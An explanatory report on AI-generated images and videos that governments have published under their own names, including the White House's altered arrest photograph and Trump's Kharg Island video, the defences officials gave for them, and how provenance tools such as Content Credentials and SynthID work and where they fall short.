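# AI-generated fabrications published by governments, and why platform safeguards struggle with them

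## What official synthetic media is and how it differs from covert propaganda

Official synthetic media is AI-generated or substantially AI-altered imagery, video or audio that a government publishes under its own name. Some of it is plainly a joke, such as a head of state in a superhero costume, and some looks like a press photograph or a news clip. An official fabrication is an item from an official account that shows something that did not happen and that a reasonable viewer could take as a real record.

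A deepfake is realistic synthetic media that falsely depicts a real person, place or event, whoever made it. A covert influence operation is a coordinated campaign to sway opinion that hides who is behind it, and it may use deepfakes or no AI at all. Everyday usage and platform rules are looser. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found that the terms "AI-generated", "deepfake" and "synthetic media" are used without consistent definitions. TikTok counts anything with any degree of AI involvement as AI-generated, while the art site Pixiv counts only work in which AI did all or most of the production.

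### How the tools work and what they cost

Most current image generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to real pictures in small steps, and the model learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts with noise and removes it in stages, guided by an encoding of the user's written request. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the picture, which takes much less computing. Video diffusion models remove noise from the whole clip at once instead of generating it frame by frame, as MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* explains.

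Altering a real photograph is even easier. The user uploads it and describes the change in ordinary words, the model redraws only that region, and the user can ask for corrections until no flaw shows. This is probably the more useful ability for deception, because nearly everything in the finished picture is real. A sceptic who checks the street or the uniforms will find them correct. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* that invented events are similarly harder to spot when the generator searches the web for accurate landmarks and weather. They also note that Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps five characters consistent from one picture to the next, so several fabricated views of one scene can seem to confirm each other.

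Any press office can now afford AI-generated video. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash makes 15-second clips at $0.07 per second, or $1.05 each, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). Google Cloud had earlier advertised $0.10 per second. *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！* (量子位, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Sand.ai charges 15 yuan, about two US dollars, for 30 seconds of high-definition video from its MAGI-2 model. Sound is now standard, and gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) ranks a model with open weights, files that anyone can download and run, among the top three for quality. An office that runs such a model on its own machines is not subject to the moderation that hosted services apply.

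Making AI video still takes some skill. A casual user who types a request into an app may need "another pass or 10", according to an MIT Technology Review explainer excerpted in RightsTech's *How do AI models generate videos?* (2025). Professionals discard far more. For one 2025 advertisement, the studio Genre.ai generated 300 to 400 clips and kept 15, according to *AI Video Goes Mainstream*. At Google's November 2026 price, 400 clips of 15 seconds would cost $420. Altering a single photograph takes far less effort. After the White House published an altered arrest photograph in January 2026, The New York Times made nearly identical versions by asking Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to change the original, according to EFF, the American digital rights group.

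### Which accounts are official

An official account is one that a government body or serving office-holder runs, or has someone else run, to communicate in that role. Ministry and police accounts clearly qualify. So does an embassy's account, even if its tone is flippant, because an embassy is a government body.

A leader's personal account counts as official when the leader uses it to do the job in public, such as to announce decisions or threaten another state. Donald Trump is the obvious example. New Lines' *Slopaganda Comes of Age* describes Trump posting dozens of AI-made images and videos from both a personal account and the White House's account, and viewers have little reason to think one account more presidential than the other. A family snapshot on the same personal account would in principle be private, but nobody can draw that line post by post, and this ambiguity benefits the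 leader.

Synthetic media posted by a political party's account is not official, even when the party governs, because the account represents an organisation seeking votes. Much of what researchers know about political synthetic media comes from election campaigns, and it may not apply to governments. A party has rivals who can respond with similar media, and it does not control the police or the regulator. A party's video does become official if a ministry reposts it, because the ministry has then published it too.

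State media is the hardest case to classify because a state broadcaster belongs to the government but presents itself as a news organisation. If every such outlet counted as official, the category would include public broadcasters with real editorial independence. Excluding them all would miss fabrications that a government publishes through a newsroom it controls. A workable rule is to count an item from state media only if officials ordered or approved it, though this is often impossible to establish from outside.

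The account that publishes a video determines whether it is official, even when a contractor made it. A video that an advertising agency makes for a ministry is official if the ministry posts it, but part of a covert influence operation if the agency spreads it through invented citizens and conceals its client. Videos that sympathisers make and post on their own are neither. Videos of Trump as a Lego figure, which drew millions of views during the 2026 war with Iran, came partly from groups sympathetic to the Iranian government and partly from individuals, according to New Lines. Without evidence that the state directed them, these videos are not official, even if they served its interests.

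### Obvious or hidden, flattering or hostile

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas et al., 2025) offers a useful way to sort political synthetic media, based on whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal promotes or denigrates its subject. Creators sometimes make the use of AI obvious with a watermark or label, but more often it is obvious because the picture looks cartoonish or too glossy to be real. The table lists the four resulting types under the paper's names, with fictional examples.

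| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotional** | *Soft fake.* A finance ministry posts a cartoon of its minister as a knight spearing a dragon called Inflation. | *Auth fake* (the subject authorised it). A president records a speech in one language, and the president's office releases it in six more, with a cloned voice and matching lips and no mention of AI. |
| **Derogatory** | *Deep roast.* A prime minister's account shows the opposition leader as a giant baby wailing in parliament. | *Deep fake.* An interior ministry posts a real photograph of a striking nurse after adding a brick to the nurse's hand. |

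Their "deep fake" is narrower than the ordinary word because it covers only hostile portrayals, which suited a study of how people depicted election candidates. For governments, the promotional, hidden type matters more. A dubbed speech misleads viewers about little more than which languages the speaker knows, but the same technique can show a minister standing in a flood that the minister never visited. It can also show a military success, as in the AI-made "footage" of burning oil tanks on Iran's Kharg Island that Trump posted, according to Cuda (2026) in *Hot Type*. Official fabrications therefore appear in both rows of the hidden column. Whether an item flatters or attacks gives some indication of motive, but the danger to the public record comes from the concealment.

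The study draws on 55 interviews with 72 people, totaling 64 hours. The researchers worked in Taiwan from 20 December 2023 to 19 January 2024, around the 13 January election, and sought out "defenders" (fact-checkers, journalists, civic technologists and officials). They spent three weeks of June 2024 in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai, just after India's national vote, and also interviewed "creators" there, including political consultants, influencers and advertisers. They chose the first participants on the advice of experts and found others through the people they met. One researcher coded all the interviews by theme.

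Defenders in India and Taiwan had braced for a wave of deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. Daepp and colleagues conclude that deception was not the main driver of AI's use. The Indian creators mostly wanted to persuade, which did not require anyone to mistake a picture for a photograph. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav described making a candidate's portrait "more cartoony" so that viewers would know it was AI, and said the message still got through. In Taiwan, the worry was distortion, meaning efforts to drown out some stories and amplify others. Audrey Tang, the digital minister, likened it to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by flooding it with requests. One technique is "AIPasta", in which operators use AI to reword the same message many times so that paid posts look like many separate opinions.

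Daepp and colleagues point to fear of legal trouble and damage to reputation to explain why there were so few deepfakes even though the tools were available. After a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused an outcry in India, one AI entrepreneur stopped making such content for a time and later added a visible watermark to everything. The owner of a successful Instagram page thought that getting caught in one deception would end the work the page brought in. Troll groups and content farms had much less to fear because their accounts are disposable.

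Creators who agree to talk to researchers from Microsoft and several universities have some reason to present themselves as persuaders rather than liars. The team interviewed no creators in Taiwan, who might have confirmed or contradicted the pattern, and did not measure what audiences believed. The finding still corrects the assumption that political synthetic media is mostly meant to fool people.

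The implications for governments are less clear. Traceability made the creators careful because they feared particular people, such as a prosecutor or a client who would stop hiring them. An official account is as traceable as an account can be, but this may do less to restrain a head of government, who has fewer such people to fear, some of them subordinates.

### Slopaganda

"AI slop" is the popular name for unwanted AI-generated content. In *Slopaganda*, Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025) combined "slop" with "propaganda" to name such content when people spread it to manipulate beliefs for political ends. They argued that it differs from older propaganda mostly in quantity: how much one operator can produce, how fast it travels, how many people it reaches and how closely it can be tailored to each of them. They therefore excluded single posts by very large accounts, such as Trump's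 AI image of Taylor Swift.

The concept has since widened. In slides also titled *Slopaganda*, Alfano, Klincewicz and Ebrahimi Fard refer to manipulating "beliefs and other attitudes", which covers contempt and loyalty as well as factual belief. In a 2026 essay for Interaksyon, *Slopaganda wars*, Alfano and Klincewicz apply the word to Trump's own posts, including a video of a crowned Trump in a fighter jet dumping faeces on protesters. The wider sense suits official accounts better, because a president does not need ten thousand variants of a message when one post will reach the audience and news coverage will spread it further.

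Unlike a deepfake, which succeeds only if someone believes it, slopaganda can succeed when nobody does. Alfano and Klincewicz remark that no one thinks Trump can fly an F-16; the point of such a video, or of one showing a Lego Trump in league with Satan, is to associate a feeling with a person through repetition. But the two categories overlap. Some slopaganda is meant to mislead, and some misleads because a joke reaches people outside its original audience who take it literally, which scholars call context collapse. New Lines suggests that realistic video may also let viewers half-believe what they would like to be true. These arguments rest on examples, and the essays include no measurements of viewers. Still, calling a post "only a meme" settles little, because the same post can be slopaganda to its intended audience and an official fabrication to everyone else.

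### When there is no one to unmask

In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes in which two Ukrainian lawmakers seemed to call for surrender. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) cites the monitoring company NewsGuard's figure of about 130,000 views in two weeks. Once defenders show that the lawmakers never said the words, and whose channels spread the clips, viewers have a reason to discount them and platforms have grounds to act. Many safeguards work in a similar way. Platforms hunt for networks of fake accounts, and AI developers forbid covert operations. Daepp and colleagues recommend tying users of AI tools to verified identities and showing an account's past record beside its posts. All of these measures are based on the expectation that an author who can be named will behave better, or will at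 least lose credibility.

A government that posts under its own name gives up anonymity but may gain credibility. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) warned that many people would assume the altered arrest photograph was accurate because a verified channel at the top of government had posted it. Verification badges are meant to protect the public from impostors, but they can also lend credibility to a fabrication when the government itself posts it.

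Governments also tend to have power over the companies that would have to act against their fabrications. Indian rules of February 2026 require platforms to label synthetic media and cut the time for responding to a government or court order from thirty-six hours to three, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). In the United States, the government is also a customer. An official inventory from January 2026 shows the Department of Homeland Security using Google's Veo 3 and Adobe's Firefly to make and edit material for the public, with between 100 and 1,000 licences, according to Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*. Acting against covert propaganda means exposing an impostor, but a company that acts against a ministry's fabrication has to publicly contradict a government that may regulate it or buy its products.

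## What governments have published and how they defended it

The altered arrest photograph that the White House posted in January 2026 was unusually easy to prove fake, because a member of Trump's cabinet had posted the original about half an hour earlier.

### The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On Sunday 18 January 2026, demonstrators entered Cities Church in Saint Paul, Minnesota, during the morning service to protest against Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports migrants. One of the church's pastors is a local ICE official. Eleven days earlier, an ICE agent had shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old mother, in Minneapolis. Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and former president of the Minneapolis NAACP, helped lead the demonstration. Federal authorities arrested her and two others on 22 January. The Justice Department's *UNITED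 STATES vs. Levy-Armstrong et al* (2026) lists two charges: conspiracy against the right of religious freedom at a place of worship, and interference with that right.

That morning Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted on X a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong has a neutral expression. Roughly 30 minutes later, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*, the White House's account posted what looked like the same photograph, except that Levy Armstrong was sobbing, with tears running down her face. In the accompanying text, the White House called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots". The post included no notice that the picture had been altered. Vice President JD Vance reposted it.

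Many X users noticed, and anyone could check by comparing the two versions. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) also describes a search for earlier copies. The original first appeared in two posts by Noem, and the weeping version does not seem to have appeared anywhere before the White House posted it. The White House therefore probably made the picture or had it made, rather than reposting someone else's fake. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told CBS News that someone had likely used AI, though the exact method was unclear. Google's watermark detector gave contradictory results.

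When reporters asked whether the photograph was altered, the White House press office sent them a link to an X post by Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director. "Enforcement of the law will continue," Dorr had written. "The memes will continue." The deputy press secretary, Abigail Jackson, shared a post mocking the criticism, according to *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026). Neither argued that the picture was genuine. Press coverage of the case mentions no correction.

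Levy Armstrong was a defendant in a criminal case, so the fabricated tears could hurt her defence as well as embarrass her. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was present at the arrest, said that she had been calm and that the fictitious picture would prejudice potential jurors. Two defence lawyers not involved in the case gave The Intercept different views. Jeffrey Lichtman thought that some people would read weakness and fear as guilt, and said he would try to use the picture as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby did not expect a judge to impose any meaningful sanction and thought the prosecution itself was the outrage.

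In early February, Kushner asked the court to loosen the conditions of Levy Armstrong's release and cited the picture as one sign of the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith", according to The New Republic's *White House’s AI-Edited Arrest Photo Comes Back to Bite Them in Court*. He also noted in the filing that the altered version made her face darker, a detail most coverage had missed. The prosecution was still going in August, when two journalists charged over the same protest asked the court to dismiss their charges, according to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *United States v. Lemon* (2026).

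### The bombing of Kharg Island

The Kharg Island video was about an event that had not happened at all, and Trump posted it during real fighting. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February 2026, and an April ceasefire had not held. On Sunday 30 August, US forces struck two rocket launchers on Larak, an Iranian island in the Strait of Hormuz. It was the first known American strike on Iran since late July. Iran responded overnight by firing missiles at two US air bases in Jordan.

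Hours after this exchange, Trump posted a video on Truth Social with the caption "Kharg Island being blown to smithereens!!! President DJT". The caption did not mention AI. Kharg is about 660 kilometres west of Larak and handled 90% of Iran's oil exports before the war. Hafezi and Lawder (2026), in *Trump vows to hit Iran hard after first exchanges of fire*, count two videos in all. The Nightly's *Donald Trump shares AI video of Kharg Island being bombed* describes a ten-second clip in which fire spreads across the island to an oil tanker, which explodes. The Washington Examiner's *Trump posts video of ‘Kharg Island being blown to smithereens’* describes a view from behind a pilot looking down on a burning industrial site.

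*Trump posts AI video of Iran’s Kharg in ‘smithereens’* (Stewart and Lawder, 2026), a Reuters report, said it was unclear whether the post was a threat or whether an attack was under way. The White House and the Defense Department did not immediately reply to questions sent outside business hours. Detection software indicated that the clip was most likely synthetic, and after several hours there was still no evidence of an attack. *Trump DID Make Post On Truth Social About Kharg Island* (Lead Stories, 2026) later reported the same result from three other detectors, and also pointed to the odd shape of the explosions and the calm of the person watching them.

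Someone looking for those flaws can see them, but a casual reader had reason to believe the caption, since the United States had already bombed Kharg twice, in mid-March and early April. According to bne IntelliNews' *Iran says Kharg oil hub remains operational after Trump AI video* (2026), those strikes hit mine depots, shelters and missile stores, and a local Iranian official put the total at 548 missiles. An attack on the oil terminal would have been far more serious, because Washington had mostly avoided Iran's oil infrastructure and Iran had promised devastating attacks on its Gulf neighbours if that changed.

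Hamid Bovard, Iran's deputy oil minister and head of its national oil company, called Trump's posts "laughable" and said work on the island had not stopped "even for a moment". He was right, but a government at war would probably have said the same after a real strike, so his denial alone was weak evidence. Readers also faced other contested claims, such as an Iranian state television report that a supertanker had caught fire after hitting two mines, which the US military denied.

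On Monday an unnamed US official told Reuters (2026) that the military had not targeted Kharg in the overnight strikes. When asked about Trump's post, Vance said that Trump liked to "switch it up" online and had meant the post as a message to Iran. The government came no closer than this to correcting the post, which was still online when Lead Stories embedded it after Vance had spoken.

Oil traders had reason to care whether Kharg was burning. Brent crude, the international benchmark, was up 2% at 07:33 GMT on Monday (FBC News, 2026, *Oil rises as US, Iran resume military attacks*) and up 3.58% an hour and a half later (AsiaOne, 2026, *Oil rises over 3% as US, Iran resumes military attacks*). It closed up 2.71% at $90.49 a barrel (McCartney, 2026, *Oil settles up by more than 2.5%*). The analysts in these reports attribute the rise to the renewed fighting, and none attributes any of it to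 the video. One adds that a British public holiday had thinned trading and made the reaction stronger.

The closing price also makes a large effect unlikely. By the close, Iran had denied the attack and news agencies had reported no sign of one. Any gain that depended on the video should have disappeared, but Brent kept most of the day's rise. The post may still have caused a brief jump on Sunday night, but checking this would require trade-by-trade prices from the minutes around it.

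### How often Trump posts synthetic media

Both cases were part of a wider pattern. In early October 2025, NBC News' *On Truth Social, Trump has embraced AI media to attack foes* reported that Trump's Truth Social account had carried "dozens" of pieces of synthetic media since the inauguration in January, about half of them in August and September. Roughly a third were videos and the rest still images. The count excludes the White House's X account and another dozen posts that used older, cruder kinds of manipulation. Trump rarely labelled the synthetic media.

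PolitiFact found 36 posts since the inauguration that used AI, of which 21 promoted Trump or the administration, 12 degraded opponents and three pushed a position on an issue. The New York Times' *How Trump Is Using Fake Imagery to Attack Enemies and Rouse Supporters* (2025) found at least 62 going back to late 2022. The Financial Times found at least 75 in 2026 by late May, according to Mediaite's *Trump Has Averaged a Whopping 19 Truth Social Posts a Day* (2026). Of those, 57 came in the first three weeks of May, compared with eight in all of April.

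These numbers cover different periods and were gathered with different methods, so they don't form a single trend line, but they suggest that Trump posts synthetic media in bursts. AI items made up about 3% of the more than 2,700 posts he made in the period that the Financial Times covered, and followers see them scattered among real announcements.

Most of the items NBC News describes would fool nobody: Trump beside a roaring lion, conducting an orchestra, or playing in the rock band Journey. Others are closer to real life. In July 2025 the account posted a fake video of FBI agents arresting Barack Obama, and in September it posted one in which a faked voice had Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, admit to a crime. A milder video, posted in October after Trump had met Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, shows Trump throwing a red hat onto someone's head in the Oval Office.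 NBC News thought this video more likely to mislead than the one with the lion, which seems right, because a viewer who knew about the meeting could easily suppose it had ended that way.

### The exchange with Iran

Iran's embassies have copied Trump's style and used it against him. Anyone can buy a blue verification badge on X, so Eurovision News Spotlight (2026), in *'Slopaganda': How Iran is using AI memes*, checked that the embassy accounts in its analysis were real. They were on the Iranian foreign ministry's published list of embassy accounts.

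The most successful of their videos animated an AI image that Trump had posted in April 2026, which showed him as a Jesus-like figure healing a man in a hospital bed. Many of his supporters objected to the image. Trump said he had thought it showed him as a doctor, and the post later disappeared. In the video, which the Iranian embassy in Tajikistan shared, Jesus flies down behind Trump and knocks him, bleeding, into hell. It drew 23.4 million views in just over two days.

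Obviously artificial videos can still convey factual claims. The embassy in Bulgaria shared one in which Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, holds up files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and orders Trump to dance. The video implies, without evidence, that Israel blackmailed Trump into the war. Viewers who know the dance is invented can still come away believing that claim.

The embassies mostly reshare other people's work. Iran's embassy in South Africa posted a song parody by Snicklink, a German comedy creator with no ties to the Iranian government. Snicklink replied with a skit in which Trump says, "You people are not supposed to publish my video."

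The Lego-style videos are harder to attribute to a government. Their best-known producer, Explosive Media, used to call itself "fully independent", but in April 2026 one of its creators told the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer" that had commissioned several projects. The commissioned videos are state propaganda, though outsiders cannot tell which ones they are. When YouTube banned the group's channel, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, protested on X that it was "independent" and did not mention that his government was a client.

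After US forces bombed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, the Iranian embassy in South Africa posted a dramatic AI-generated video of the children and the pilots, according to *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran* (Alpert, 2026). The video depicts a real atrocity with invented scenes. It arguably harms the historical record more than the Lego figures do, because people who later learn that it was synthetic may start to doubt the real photographs of Minab.

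Trump posted AI images of exploding Iranian drones and a sunken Iranian navy one Saturday in May 2026, among 16 posts in 90 minutes, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 79, Unloads Avalanche of AI Slop in Truth Social Spiral* (2026). The White House also released videos that combined footage of air strikes with memes and clips from the game Call of Duty. These seem to have involved no AI, according to Axios' *The first AI-era war is a "slopaganda" battle to control memes*.

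### Hungary and California

Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, was more open about using AI. Before the election of 12 April 2026, he posted a video on Facebook in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, phones the opposition leader Péter Magyar and tells him, in Hungarian, to send money to Ukraine. Magyar replies that they must win the election first. Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video* quotes Orbán's caption, which said the scene was for now "only the work of artificial intelligence" and warned that a bad decision on 12 April could make it real.

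Although the video's caption disclosed how it was made, Magyar called it a "fake video", announced legal action and asked supporters to report it to Meta, Facebook's owner. His objection has some basis, because the video showed two real people saying things neither had said and presented this as a forecast. Still, it is hard to see who could have mistaken it for a recording. The video was also campaign material on a prime minister's account, so it falls between official and party media.

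American Democrats have used the same tools. At the end of September 2025, the press office of California governor Gavin Newsom posted an AI-generated video on X attacking Vance, according to NBC News. By then, Trump had made Newsom the subject of three AI posts. The press office's account is as official as the White House's, though one retaliatory video is far less than Trump has posted.

The table compares the main cases. "None reported" means that press coverage mentions no notice or correction.

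| Item | How real it looks | Notice that it was AI | Real event it touches | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House: Levy Armstrong in tears, January 2026 | Real photograph with a changed face | None | Her arrest that day | None reported; a spokesman called it a meme |
| Trump: Kharg Island in flames, August 2026 | Video with visible flaws | None | US strike on Larak hours earlier | None from Trump; Vance explained it as a "message" |
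| Trump: himself as Jesus, April 2026 | Plainly invented | None reported | None, though Trump was feuding with the pope | Post removed |
| Iranian embassy in Tajikistan: Jesus strikes Trump, April 2026 | Plainly invented | None reported | Trump's Jesus post | None reported |
| Iranian embassy in South Africa: the Minab school, 2026 | Dramatised scenes | None reported | The US bombing of the school | None reported |
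| Orbán: von der Leyen's phone call, 2026 | Realistic faces, film-like staging | Yes, in the caption | Election and aid to Ukraine | None reported |

### Officials who were fooled

Officials who post a fake because they believe it deserve a different judgment from a press office that commissions one knowing it is false. A minister who mistakes a synthetic clip for news has been careless, but can repair most of the damage by admitting the mistake.

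It is often impossible to tell whether the AI posts on Trump's account originated there. NBC News found that many, if not most, seem to come from other people who published them first, and the creators often remain unknown. Trump has used this as a defence. In May 2025, after an AI image of him as pope appeared on Truth Social and on a White House account, he said that he had nothing to do with it and that "somebody did it in fun". Someone else may have made the image, but that does not explain how it reached two official accounts.

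The best candidate for an honest mistake is a deepfake video that Trump posted in September 2025. It showed him and his daughter-in-law Lara Trump promoting "medbeds", imaginary devices that some online communities believe can cure almost anything. The video soon disappeared from his account. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the president "saw the video and posted it and then took it down", and that he had every right to, since it was his social media. She did not say whether he had believed it. That would be a strange mistake, because he would have had to forget that he never recorded the speech. Removing the video without explanation also did nothing to correct viewers who had already believed it.

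*Trump Shares AI Video* (Walker, 2026) noted the day after the post that it was not immediately clear whether Trump thought the Kharg video was real. Vance's account implies that Trump knew it was fake, because it describes the post as a deliberate message to an enemy. Trump was also the person most likely to know whether he had ordered an attack on Iran's main oil terminal. It would be at least as worrying if he had learned of a major strike by his own forces from an online clip and shared it.

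The White House's use of the Levy Armstrong picture is the hardest to explain innocently, because no earlier copy has turned up. Vice President Vance may have reposted it knowing that it was altered, or he may have trusted the White House's account.

### The case for the memes

Officials have rarely defended these posts at length, but their remarks amount to a reasonable argument that political satire is old and governments are entitled to use it. The White House put it bluntly on X in July 2025: "Nowhere in the Constitution does it say we can't post banger memes." When Trump posted the fighter-jet video that October, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told reporters that Trump was "using satire to make a point", Time reported.

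The other half of the defence is that the posts get attention. A government that wants to reach people who ignore press releases has to compete with everything else on their phones, and strange pictures do well there. The administration's accounts gained more than 16 million followers across platforms between the inauguration and September 2025, according to a White House official cited by PBS. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, made a similar point to Axios about both sides of the Iran war, saying that instantly recognisable images reach people with no interest in politics. Leavitt argued that the posts also make the president more transparent, because the public hears from him directly.

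On this view, nobody is deceived. An Associated Press article quoted by Media Matters called the AI portraits of Trump "self-evident in their fictitiousness". Alpert, who worked in the Biden-Harris administration and criticizes the practice, agrees that Trump's followers do not expect the posts to be literally true. If that is right, there is as little reason to fact-check a picture of Trump as pope as there is to fact-check a political cartoon.

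The defence works for most of the items in this section. Nobody is likely to believe that Trump conducts an orchestra or that Jesus assaulted him. One can find the fighter-jet video disgusting or beneath a president without calling it a deception. The defence is even stronger for Orbán's video, because the caption said what it was.

The satire defense does not work for the Levy Armstrong photograph. Satire depends on the audience noticing the exaggeration, and here the only exaggeration was on one woman's face in an otherwise genuine photograph of an arrest. The text beside it made factual accusations. David Rand, who studies misinformation at Cornell, told Huamani that the image's purpose was "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoons. He presumed that calling it a meme was meant to shield the White House from criticism.

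Many people on X spotted the change, but they could do so easily because Noem had posted the original. If Noem had waited a day, or if the White House had held the only photograph, critics would have had little evidence beyond the word of Levy Armstrong's lawyer and contradictory results from a watermark detector.

The most candid defence came from Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team. Henry said that "terminally online" people would recognise the picture as a meme at once. Grandparents might not, he said, but because it "looks real" they would ask their children or grandchildren about it, and a fierce reaction would help it spread. Henry is probably right about how such posts spread, but his account is inconsistent with the claim that nobody is fooled, since some viewers must be unsure whether the picture is genuine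 before they ask, and not every grandparent will ask.

Vice President Vance defended the Kharg video as a signal to Iran rather than a joke. Threats are a normal part of war, and an AI picture of a burning oil terminal might convey one efficiently. The Iranian government was in no danger of being misled, since it had its own people on the island. The defence would be strong if the caption had read "this could be Kharg Island".

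However, the caption was in the present tense, and the rest of the world was reading it too. A year earlier, when Trump was posting AI pictures that hinted at future policy, Daniel Schiff, who helps run a database of political deepfakes at Purdue University, told NBC News that viewers could not tell whether they were seeing something that would happen or something the administration merely wanted. With Kharg, viewers also had to consider whether it was already happening, and professional reporters could not rule that out for several hours.

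Vance also said that Trump would be the first to admit that he "doesn't make announcements about military actions on social media", which, if true, would have given readers good reason to ignore the post. The Associated Press' *Vance says Trump likes to 'switch it up'* (2026) calls the comment "puzzling", because Trump makes virtually all his military announcements on that account. This is the biggest weakness of the meme defence when heads of government use it. A comedian's audience knows that everything on the comedian's page is comedy, but Trump's readers see posts about real and invented strikes on the same account, sometimes on the same night, and have to work out which are real.

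The argument that these posts attract attention is harder to refute. The posts do get seen, which explains why officials publish them, but it doesn't show that people approve of them. In a 2025 Ipsos survey for Boston University, 84% of respondents said that AI-generated content should carry a clear label. Orbán's label took one sentence. A label would have done little to undermine the Kharg video if Trump's aim was only to threaten Iran, or the Levy Armstrong picture if the aim was only to make people laugh.

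Critics also worry that others will follow the White House's example. Ramesh Srinivasan, a professor at UCLA, told Huamani that when it shares unlabelled synthetic content, it gives others in positions of power permission to do the same. Newsom's press office is a good example, because it took up the format as a direct reply to Trump. The Iranian embassies fit only partly. They borrowed Trump's manner and in one case his picture, but Iran's government had been making propaganda since 1979 and hardly needed permission. Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, said that people should be able to rely on what their government tells them, and that a realistic fake from a credible source fixes in their minds "an idea of what's happening, instead of showing what is actually happening".

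## Whether provenance marks reach the viewer when the source is a government

Viewers cannot count on a government to admit using AI, so technology companies have built tools to help them find out. Most of these tools depend on provenance, which is recorded information about where a file came from and how it has changed. A camera or an AI tool can attach a signed record to a file, and an AI tool can also hide a watermark in the picture. When a file has neither, a classifier can estimate from the pixels whether AI made it.

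### Signed records

The main standard for signed records is Content Credentials. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

A camera that supports the standard computes a hash of each photograph, a short code that changes if the picture is altered. It puts the hash in a record called a manifest, along with statements about the picture, such as which camera took it and when, and signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. An editing program can later add its own manifest that lists the edits and refers to the earlier one, so the file builds up a history. C2PA (2025) calls the earlier files "ingredients", and a prompt given to an AI generator can be an ingredient too.

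*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes how software checks such a file. The software looks for a signed manifest and confirms that the signer has a valid certificate from an authority on a trust list. It then recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to recognise genuine websites. C2PA keeps its own trust list, open to any certificate authority that meets its security requirements.

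If every check succeeds, the viewer knows who signed the file and that the picture has not changed since. If the hashes differ, something has changed, though perhaps only because a website resized the picture. A missing manifest proves nothing, because most genuine photographs never had one. Manifests are also easily lost. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them, and C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against complete removal.

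### Watermarks

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. The best-known system is Google's SynthID, which *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes in detail. After a generator produces an image, a neural network called an encoder makes changes to it that people cannot see. A second network, the decoder, looks for the pattern those changes leave. The watermark can contain a short code, which Google uses to serve different models and users. Google said in May 2026 that SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos (Tech Newsday, *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID*, 2026).

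Watermark detection is statistical. An unmarked photograph can resemble a marked one by chance, and editing can weaken a real mark, so the developer has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the tool reports a watermark. A stricter threshold wrongly flags fewer unmarked images but misses more marked ones. Gowal and colleagues compared systems at a setting where each would wrongly flag one unmarked image in a thousand. They also allow for a detector that declines to answer when the evidence is unclear.

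A positive watermark check is strong evidence that a particular company's tool generated or edited at least part of the picture. In July 2026, Snopes fact-checkers found a SynthID mark in a widely shared image of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Watermarks have also appeared in official posts. On 4 August 2026, Trump posted a picture of himself between the Second World War generals Patton and MacArthur. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, ran it through OpenAI's checking tool, which found a SynthID watermark showing that an OpenAI product had made it.

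That case also shows that a negative result is weak evidence that a picture is not AI-generated. OpenAI now uses Google's watermarking technology, but each company's checker recognises only content from its own products. Google's tool could have correctly reported that Google AI had not made the Patton picture. Meta uses a separate watermark, and a model that someone runs on their own computer may add none.

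Provenance marks are particularly weak on small edits, and the most damaging alteration to a news photograph may be a small one. Google warned that some changes made with Reimagine, a feature of its photo editor, may be too small for SynthID to label and detect, such as recolouring a small flower in the background.

### Classifiers

A classifier needs no cooperation from whoever made the image. Its developers train it on real and synthetic pictures to detect statistical differences between them, and it then scores each new picture. Hive's classifier gave the Patton picture a score of 99.7%, according to Payne. Nvidia released a classifier for video in summer 2026, and the European Broadcasting Union tried it with mixed results (EBU, 2026).

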